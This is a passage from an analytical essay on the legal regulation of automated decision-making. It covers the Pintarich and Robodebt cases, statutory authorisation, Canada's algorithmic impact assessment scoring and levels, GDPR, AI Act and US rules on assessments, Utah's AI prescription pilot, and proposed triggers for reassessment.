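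### Pintarich and the letter that was not a decision

The duty to inquire matters only if an official has made a decision. In Australia, a taxpayer lost about A$300,000 because two judges found that no one had made a decision in his case.

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it produced before it went out. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and refused to cancel most of the remaining interest.

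In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. All three agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as saying that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that to decide to cancel interest, an official must both reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

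Justice Kerr dissented because he thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if officials could disown what looked like a decision by saying they had meant something else. He would have considered whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether other people would take the letter for a decision. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be, because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work.

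The ruling has limits. The majority accepted that their definition might not suit every legal issue, and they did not hold that software can never make a decision. Pintarich also asked too late to argue that the letter was a binding contract or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on.

Even so, the majority's test could produce odd results. Suppose an agency's software sends one person a letter cancelling a debt and another a letter demanding money, and no official has thought about either. Under the test, perhaps neither letter would count as a decision. The first person then couldn't rely on the cancellation, and the second might have a strong argument that no debt exists but would have no decision to appeal against. Kerr's approach seems better for people who deal with government, since they can see the letter but not what the official was thinking.

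The test also does little to control decision aids. An officer who spends five seconds on a recommendation before signing it has probably reached a conclusion, even if carelessly, and so would have made a decision. A claimant would have to argue instead that the officer ignored relevant facts or left the choice to the tool.

### Robodebt and a formula with no basis in law

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong for a different reason. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the income people had declared with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the period they had worked, or over the whole year, and treat the average as their fortnightly income.

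Suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, although every declaration was correct. They then had to find old payslips to disprove a debt that the government had no evidence for.

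In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not valid, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill about payments from a related class action settlement, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

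An official who did the same arithmetic by hand and signed every letter would have made the same legal mistake, and staff had sometimes used averages before the scheme began. Automation made the mistake far more common and removed many of the people who might have noticed it. An official who had to check each person's payslips might have stopped many of the unlawful debts.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

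Legislators can avoid the problem of delegation by expressly permitting an authority to automate decisions. Kerr mentions an Australian act of 2011 on registering business names, under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and the authority has no discretion. The Dutch regulator's demand that a specific law permit some automated selections serves a similar purpose.

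Such a clause solves the problem in *Pintarich*, because the agency can no longer say that nobody made up their mind. It would not have made Robodebt lawful. Australian social security law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions, but the program still had to apply the rules in the statute, and the averaging formula did not. Parliament could also have made averaging lawful, but the person in the example would then have had a lawful debt for money they were never overpaid.

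Authorisation also works badly where a statute calls for judgement. A computer can reliably check whether a claimant is over 66, but "severe need" may depend on facts the programmers did not foresee. If Parliament lets software decide such claims, it either turns the standard into a fixed formula or leaves the software's designers to choose what the standard means. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), tells departments that Senate committees will check whether a bill would automate discretionary decisions, and whether the system would inflexibly apply set criteria to cases that deserve individual attention.

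Australia has been slow to adopt general rules. After the Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework, the government agreed in 2023 to consider one (Brookes, *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*). A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government again asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

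Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September that she presents as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, without giving agencies any new power to automate. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, and generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgements. A private member's bill seldom passes without government support, but Parliament can still deal with automation one programme at a time. In August it passed a bill on disability support amid a dispute about automation that Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, compares to the Robodebt scandal.

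The UK has reformed data protection law faster than public law. Since February 2026, public authorities have been able to automate many significant decisions that they need to take for a public task. But Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, stresses that administrative law still applies. A council could therefore provide every safeguard in the UK GDPR and still act unlawfully if a statute requires an officer's judgement and no officer exercises it. In February 2025 the House of Lords passed a bill that would require public authorities to assess their systems before using them and ensure that officials can challenge the output, but Shoosmiths thought it unlikely to progress without government support. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has also chosen automated decisions in the public sector as a project, according to Local Government Lawyer.

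Authorisation therefore supplies a missing legal power, but for most other problems it changes who is responsible. If software decides 500,000 claims a year and gets 2% wrong, the minister or department head is legally responsible for 10,000 mistakes in cases they never saw. The people who could have prevented those mistakes are the ones who chose the formula, tested the system and approved it. Shifting responsibility can be an improvement, because a caseworker shouldn't take the blame for a faulty formula, and one successful court case can end its use for everyone. But a statute that only treats the computer's decision as the minister's does not ensure that anyone tests the system. A better clause would name the official who must approve the system, require evidence that it applies the law correctly, and make that evidence public.

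### When the deployer is a private company

A private employer needs no statute to reject a job applicant. It may let software decide, apply a pass mark of 60 without exceptions, and ignore facts that a public authority would have to consider. It generally has this freedom because nobody is obliged to hire a particular person, but it loses some of that freedom when it signs a contract or a regulation applies. Shoosmiths explains that a private company in the UK can now often rely on its "legitimate interests" to automate decisions if it doesn't use sensitive data. In Australia, privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions from 10 December 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025)).

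The difference between the duties of public and private bodies can seem arbitrary to the person affected. The Houston teachers could invoke the constitution because a public school district employed them. Teachers at a private school that used the same software and secret scores would have needed to base a similar claim on their contract or on employment or discrimination law. A bank's refusal of a loan may also do someone more harm than a council's refusal of a parking permit, even though the council has more duties. The usual justification is that people can try another bank but not another council, which is less convincing when most banks buy their scores from the same agency.

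Public authorities buy many of their tools from private companies but remain responsible for the decisions. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less able to identify risks. An authority can protect itself by buying a tool only if the contract gives it the test results and lets it check the system. Without those terms, its officials may be unable to make the inquiries the law expects of them, and a court may not accept the supplier's trade secrets as an excuse for not making them.

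## How assessments are scaled to a tool's role and stakes

An authority that has to find out whether a tool works also needs to record what it found and who accepted the remaining risk, usually in an impact assessment. Many private companies have to write these assessments too. A thorough one takes staff time and sometimes outside experts, so demanding the same assessment for every tool would be wasteful. EDPS (2026) applies this reasoning to human oversight, advising more formal and robust arrangements for high-risk uses than for low-risk ones. The risk depends on how badly a wrong decision would hurt the affected person and on the output's operative force.

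### Why severity and influence both matter

Suppose a city uses one tool to renew library cards automatically and another to advise officers on disability benefits. The library tool decides every case, while officers often disagree with the benefits tool. A rule based only on influence would require a longer assessment for the library tool, even though its worst mistake would only mean that someone has to bring proof of address to the front desk.

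A rule based only on severity would treat all tools for disability benefits alike. Suppose two offices each decide 10,000 claims a year. A tool changes 20 outcomes at the first office and 2,000 at the second, and a quarter of the changes are wrong at both. The first tool then harms five people and the second harms 500. A rough formula combines these factors:

expected harm = cases × share of outcomes changed × share of those changes that are wrong × harm from each wrong decision

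The formula is only a guide to how much effort to put into assessing a tool. If a mistake could wrongly separate a child from its parents, an agency should examine the tool carefully even if the tool rarely changes a decision.

Before anyone has used a tool, an office can work out what happens to someone who wrongly loses a benefit, but it can't yet measure how many outcomes the tool will change. An early assessment therefore has to estimate the tool's influence from its position in the institution. A later one can replace that estimate with a measurement.

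### The tools that Canada's directive covers

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has scaled its departments' duties to a tool's expected impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these duties as an internal rule, issued on behalf of the cabinet committee that oversees the departments' administration. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

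Canada's directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a department must comply even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive covers a tool that recommends refusing a benefit, and also one that summarizes a client's file. Colorado's new act would exclude a tool that only summarized files. The technology doesn't have to be AI, but the directive excludes software that only performs calculations or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

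The rules apply to a pilot if its output contributes to decisions about real clients, so a department cannot avoid them by calling a working system an experiment.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute places it outside the directive. This is a large gap because few federal bodies make decisions about so many people.

### How the Canadian questionnaire produces a score

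A department assesses its system by completing an online questionnaire, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a share of the maximum, place the system in one of four levels:

- Level I, up to 25%: little or no impact;
- Level II, 26% to 50%: moderate impact;
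- Level III, 51% to 75%: high impact;
- Level IV, 76% or more: very high impact.

Questions about impact, such as how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, account for at most 52 points, and the type of decision accounts for another eight. Questions about data can add up to 55, and the remaining questions concern the project, the system and the algorithm. A tool that scored the maximum on impact and decision type and zero on everything else would get 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Such a tool is unlikely, because severe decisions usually involve personal data and other risks. Still, the score depends heavily on factors other than the effect on the person.

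Mitigation can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The department needs 62 points to qualify, and there is no partial deduction for fewer. A system with 95 risk points would be at Level III without the deduction (56%) and Level II with it (48%).

Some of those measures, such as testing the data for bias, should improve decisions. Others have little to do with whether a claimant gets the right result. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists questions about whether the department will publish the system's data and whether it will run the system on a closed network. Both measures may be sensible, but neither is a good reason to require less human involvement in a decision.

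### What each level requires

The table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which sets out the amendments proposed in November 2024. The final version of June 2025 may differ in detail.

| Level | Expert review | Notice | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | A plain-language notice that a system makes or assists the decision | A published description of how the system works | The system may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it |
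| II | At least one expert, with the review or a summary published | As for Level I | Also an individual explanation when the department refuses a benefit or service | As for Level I |
| III | As for Level II | The notice must also direct people to the published description | As for Level II | A person makes the final decision and reviews the output for accuracy |
| IV | At least two experts | As for Level III | As for Level II | As for Level III |

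The level also determines who can approve the system: an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, the department's most senior official at Level III, and the Treasury Board at Level IV. The 2023 directive already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but it required no notice at Level I.

At every level, a department must test the system for bias, monitor its results, consult lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

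The individual explanation must describe how officers used the output. A claimant refused by an officer who read a recommendation would therefore learn as much as one refused by software alone. This requirement removes much of the difference that European data protection law makes between the two.

### A benefits tool in three positions

Suppose a Canadian department buys a tool that reads disability claims and recommends approval or refusal. In the advisory position, an officer reads each claim and decides it. In the default position, the recommendation takes effect after five days unless an officer writes reasons against it. In the automatic position, the tool sends the decision immediately.

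Most of the department's answers are the same in all three positions. The tool uses the same health data, a wrongly refused claimant loses the same income, and the loss is equally hard to reverse. Only the answer about the type of automation clearly changes, and the questionnaire offers just two options for it, "full" or "partial". The points below are invented, on the assumption that full automation scores four points more than partial.

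| | Advisory | Default | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of automation | Partial | Unclear | Full |
| Severity, duration and reversibility | Same | Same | Same |
| Personal data | Same | Same | Same |
| Risk points out of 169 | 83 (49%) | 83 or 87 | 87 (51%) |
| Level without the deduction | II | II or III | III |
| Level with the deduction | II | II | II |

The default is hard to classify because officers can stop any refusal, but the tool decides every claim they don't reach in time. In its discussion of partial automation, the Government of Canada's guide includes the case where a system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it. A department could cite this to tick "partial", even if its officers review very few claims before the five days end.

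Without the deduction, the department may not use the automatic version, because a person has to make the final decision at Level III. The default is also doubtful at that level, since an officer who lets five days pass has not reviewed anything for accuracy. If the department then gains one more mitigation point and reaches 62, the tool drops to Level II, and under the directive it may refuse disability claims without a person's decision. The statute that creates the benefit might still require an officer's judgement.

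These changes depend on the score being close to a boundary. If the other answers added ten more points, all three versions would be at Level III before the deduction, and the type of automation would not affect the level.

The other duties hardly change. Whatever the tool's role, the department has to assess and test it, consult an outside expert, notify claimants and explain each refusal. The Canadian system is therefore closest to the view that having a human reviewer should not reduce the department's duties, although the impact level determines whether it needs a reviewer.

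The questionnaire measures influence much less precisely than severity. It includes a question on whether the department will log overrides, but none on how many there are, how many claims each officer handles, or whether officers must give written reasons only when they disagree with the system. A department that gives officers six minutes per claim could get the same score as one that gives them 40. Departments describe the system's role in their own words, so a careful department could include these facts, but it isn't required to.

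In practice, an aid can be rated above the lowest level. PSPC, the federal procurement department, rated a prototype AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases at Level II while it was still designing the tool, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*.

### When other rules require an assessment

Lawmakers elsewhere use quite different triggers.

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Tools that only advise | When to update it |
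|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 35 | Use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people | Covered if significant decisions are based on the tool's evaluation | When the risk changes |
| AI Act Article 27 | First use of a high-risk system by certain deployers, mainly public bodies | Covered if the system is high-risk | When the deployer considers the assessment out of date |
| California's privacy regulations | Automated technology used for a significant decision, and several other risky uses of data | Outside the first trigger if a person is properly involved | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |
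| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is "a principal basis" for a federal decision with a significant effect | Covered if the advice carries enough weight | On a schedule the agency sets |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or assists a federal administrative decision | Covered | On a schedule, and when the system's functionality or scope changes |

Article 35 of the GDPR specifically requires an assessment where an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35 omits that word, so the Article 29 Working Party concluded that it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. An employer that scores 1,000 applicants would probably need an assessment whether it rejects them automatically on the score or has a recruiter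 consider it. The employer must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and explain how it will reduce them. It does not have to publish the assessment, but it must consult the regulator if it can't sufficiently reduce a high risk.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that assess creditworthiness, and companies that price life or health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry one out, even though its hiring tool is high-risk. The organisations covered must describe how they will use the system, who it will affect, what could go wrong and who will oversee it, and then notify the authorities of the results.

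Article 27 is among the postponed high-risk duties, so until December 2027 a European benefits office mostly has to rely on Article 35.

California's rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before its rules on automated decisions. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses they had already begun. As with the rules on automated decisions, a recruiter's careful review can remove the need for an assessment. The business may still need one if, for instance, it uses sensitive data or systematically observes workers to infer how well they perform. The assessment must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to privacy. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits.

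In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Human oversight does not by itself take a tool out of this category.

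The test rightly combines severity and influence, but the agency must judge influence before it has measured it. If an official considers a fraud score, a bank statement and an interview, the agency might say that the interview was the principal basis and the score only supported it. The phrase "a principal basis" makes that argument harder, because it allows a decision to have more than one. But a senior official in the same agency decides whether the test is met, and can also waive the required practices in some circumstances.

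Article 35 seems to be the best of these triggers for decision aids. It covers advice without requiring anyone to rank the reasons for a decision, and it applies to private companies as well as governments. Its weakness is that an affected person usually won't see the assessment, whereas Canadian departments must publish theirs.

### A pilot in which the physician steps back

A tool's role can also change after its assessment. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of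 topical treatments.

The AI is a decision aid for the first 100 patients, but patient 101 receives a solely automated decision. The software might be identical in both cases, and the possible harm to each patient is the same, but the AI's output has much more authority over patient 101.

The rules in the table do not govern the pilot, but they differ on when such a change calls for a new assessment. Article 35 fits best because the risk changes when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance. In California, a business must update its assessment if a change makes a safeguard less effective. It has up to 45 days to do so, during which the AI could treat hundreds of patients.

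Canadian departments must review an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada's guide gives examples of changes that require a review, such as better analytical capabilities or a different group of clients, and of changes that don't, such as security patches. The list is not exhaustive, but its examples all concern the system, its clients or the service, and none covers staff who stop checking the system's output. A department whose staff had stopped checking might therefore not realise that it needed to complete the questionnaire again and change its answer from "partial" to "full".

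It would be better to write the assessment for a pilot like Utah's at the start and update it before each new stage, using the results so far. The organisers planned all three stages in advance, so a single assessment could cover them, but it would have to predict how well the AI performs, which the first stage is meant to find out.

The number of patients alone is not enough to justify the next stage. If a physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 prescriptions, that limit falls to about 0.6%. If a treatment is unsafe for one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients is someone it would harm, so the physician may never see how the AI handles such a case.

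A small weekly sample would be slow to find such a fault. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a week and one was wrong, a random check of 20 would have a 10% chance of including it. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes are minor and the short list excludes the most dangerous drugs, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for heart medication.

### Measurable triggers for a new assessment

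None of these rules gives a figure for how much a tool's influence may change before an organisation has to reassess it. The triggers below are inferences from the evidence on human review, not legal requirements, and the exact numbers are debatable. An organisation would write a new assessment if:

- staff are about to move from approving outputs to checking them afterwards, or from checking every case to checking a sample;
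- blind review shows that the share of outcomes the tool changes has moved by ten percentage points since the last assessment;
- the average time that reviewers spend on a case falls by a quarter;
- a random audit finds more wrong refusals than the last assessment said was acceptable, counting cases that nobody contested;
- a group that made up less than 5% of the test cases now makes up more than 10% of the real ones.

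The ten-point trigger allows for chance variation. If an office reviews 400 cases blind each year, the measured share can differ by up to about seven points between two years without any real change. A smaller office would have a larger margin of error, so it would need to combine several years of data or use a higher trigger.

The trigger based on reviewers' time is useful because an office can check it every week with almost no effort. It will sometimes raise a false alarm, for example if a better screen layout lets officers find documents faster, and then a short note would be enough. But if the office has given each officer more claims, the tool has probably become more influential.

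Missing data should count as a reason to reassess, because an office could otherwise avoid most of these triggers by not collecting the figures. Under the Canadian questionnaire, by contrast, a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. That rule is strict for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because not knowing lowers the score.

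### Whether organisations carry out the assessments

For its October 2024 report *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch public bodies about their AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Some of the systems were experiments or minor internal tools, so not every missing assessment broke a rule.

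Canada has had similar difficulties. In 2024, Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, published a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or considered. The government had by then published fewer than 20 assessments. The gap shows how little an outsider could learn from the official list. It doesn't give a compliance rate, because the directive didn't cover many of the tools, which either predated it or did not contribute to decisions about individuals.

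One stated goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a summary of how the system meets the directive before the department starts using it. The following year, the government published its first register of AI systems, compiled partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so it presumably did not already have a complete list.

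Departments may also have struggled because the requirements were vague. A witness who had worked on the directive told members of Parliament that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but that it "wasn't developed" (transcript on openparliament.ca). A department can answer "yes" to a question about testing for bias whether it did a thorough study or took a quick look at a spreadsheet.

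Missing assessments matter most when the public does not know that the tool exists. Palmiotto notes that the public did not learn of the Home Office's visa streaming tool until 2020, five years after officials began using it. Applicants could not challenge a risk rating they had never heard of. A published assessment would have let campaigners object in the first year.

### Self-scoring and paperwork

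The organisation that wants to use a tool normally does the assessment, and a low score saves it money and time. New York City's audit law has a similar weakness. In Canada the incentive to score low is strongest near a boundary between levels, because a department that scores 26% instead of 25% has to pay for an expert review and explain each refusal individually.

One published assessment covers a machine-learning tool for the workload in Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department scored the tool at 30 points, which is Level I. The rules at the time did not require peer review of the tool or notice to claimants. The department said that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. That safeguard protects claimants less if they don't know that software has affected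 how the office handles their file.

Nothing suggests that the department scored its tool dishonestly, but a small disagreement over the scoring might have changed the result. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and three more points would have put the department's tool at Level II.

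Expert review cannot correct this kind of error, because only systems at Level II and above receive it. The tools that most need a second opinion are those that a department has wrongly placed at Level I. The government could fix this cheaply by asking outside experts to rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year. If they rescored ten out of 50 and found three that belonged at a higher level, the government would have good reason to check the other 40.

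Defenders of self-scoring can reply that the department knows the system best, and that an outside assessor would depend on the department for information. A fixed questionnaire also makes the department commit to specific answers. When those answers are public, a journalist or a claimants' group can point to exactly which question the department got wrong. This reply is fairly strong for Canada, but it doesn't help with assessments under Article 35 of the GDPR, which organisations can keep private.

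Critics also worry that assessments become a formality. An official can copy the answers from a previous project, attach a privacy policy and never look at the document again. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The group, which campaigns on AI safety, also wanted mandatory safety cases, in which an organisation argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. That would be excessive for a tool that sorts routine correspondence but seems reasonable for one that can stop somebody's only income.

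An organisation has a reason to get its assessment right if it knows a judge may read it. When the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition in 2020, it also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, because the assessment rested on the mistaken view that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy.

Even a poor assessment can be useful to the people a tool affects. If a department states that officers spend 20 minutes on each claim and its records show an average of four, a claimant's lawyer can point to a specific false statement. Without the assessment, the department would never have had to give a number. Canada could increase this benefit by adding a few questions to the 106 in its assessment, on how long reviewers have for each case, what happens if they do nothing, and how many outcomes the tool changed in its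 last test.
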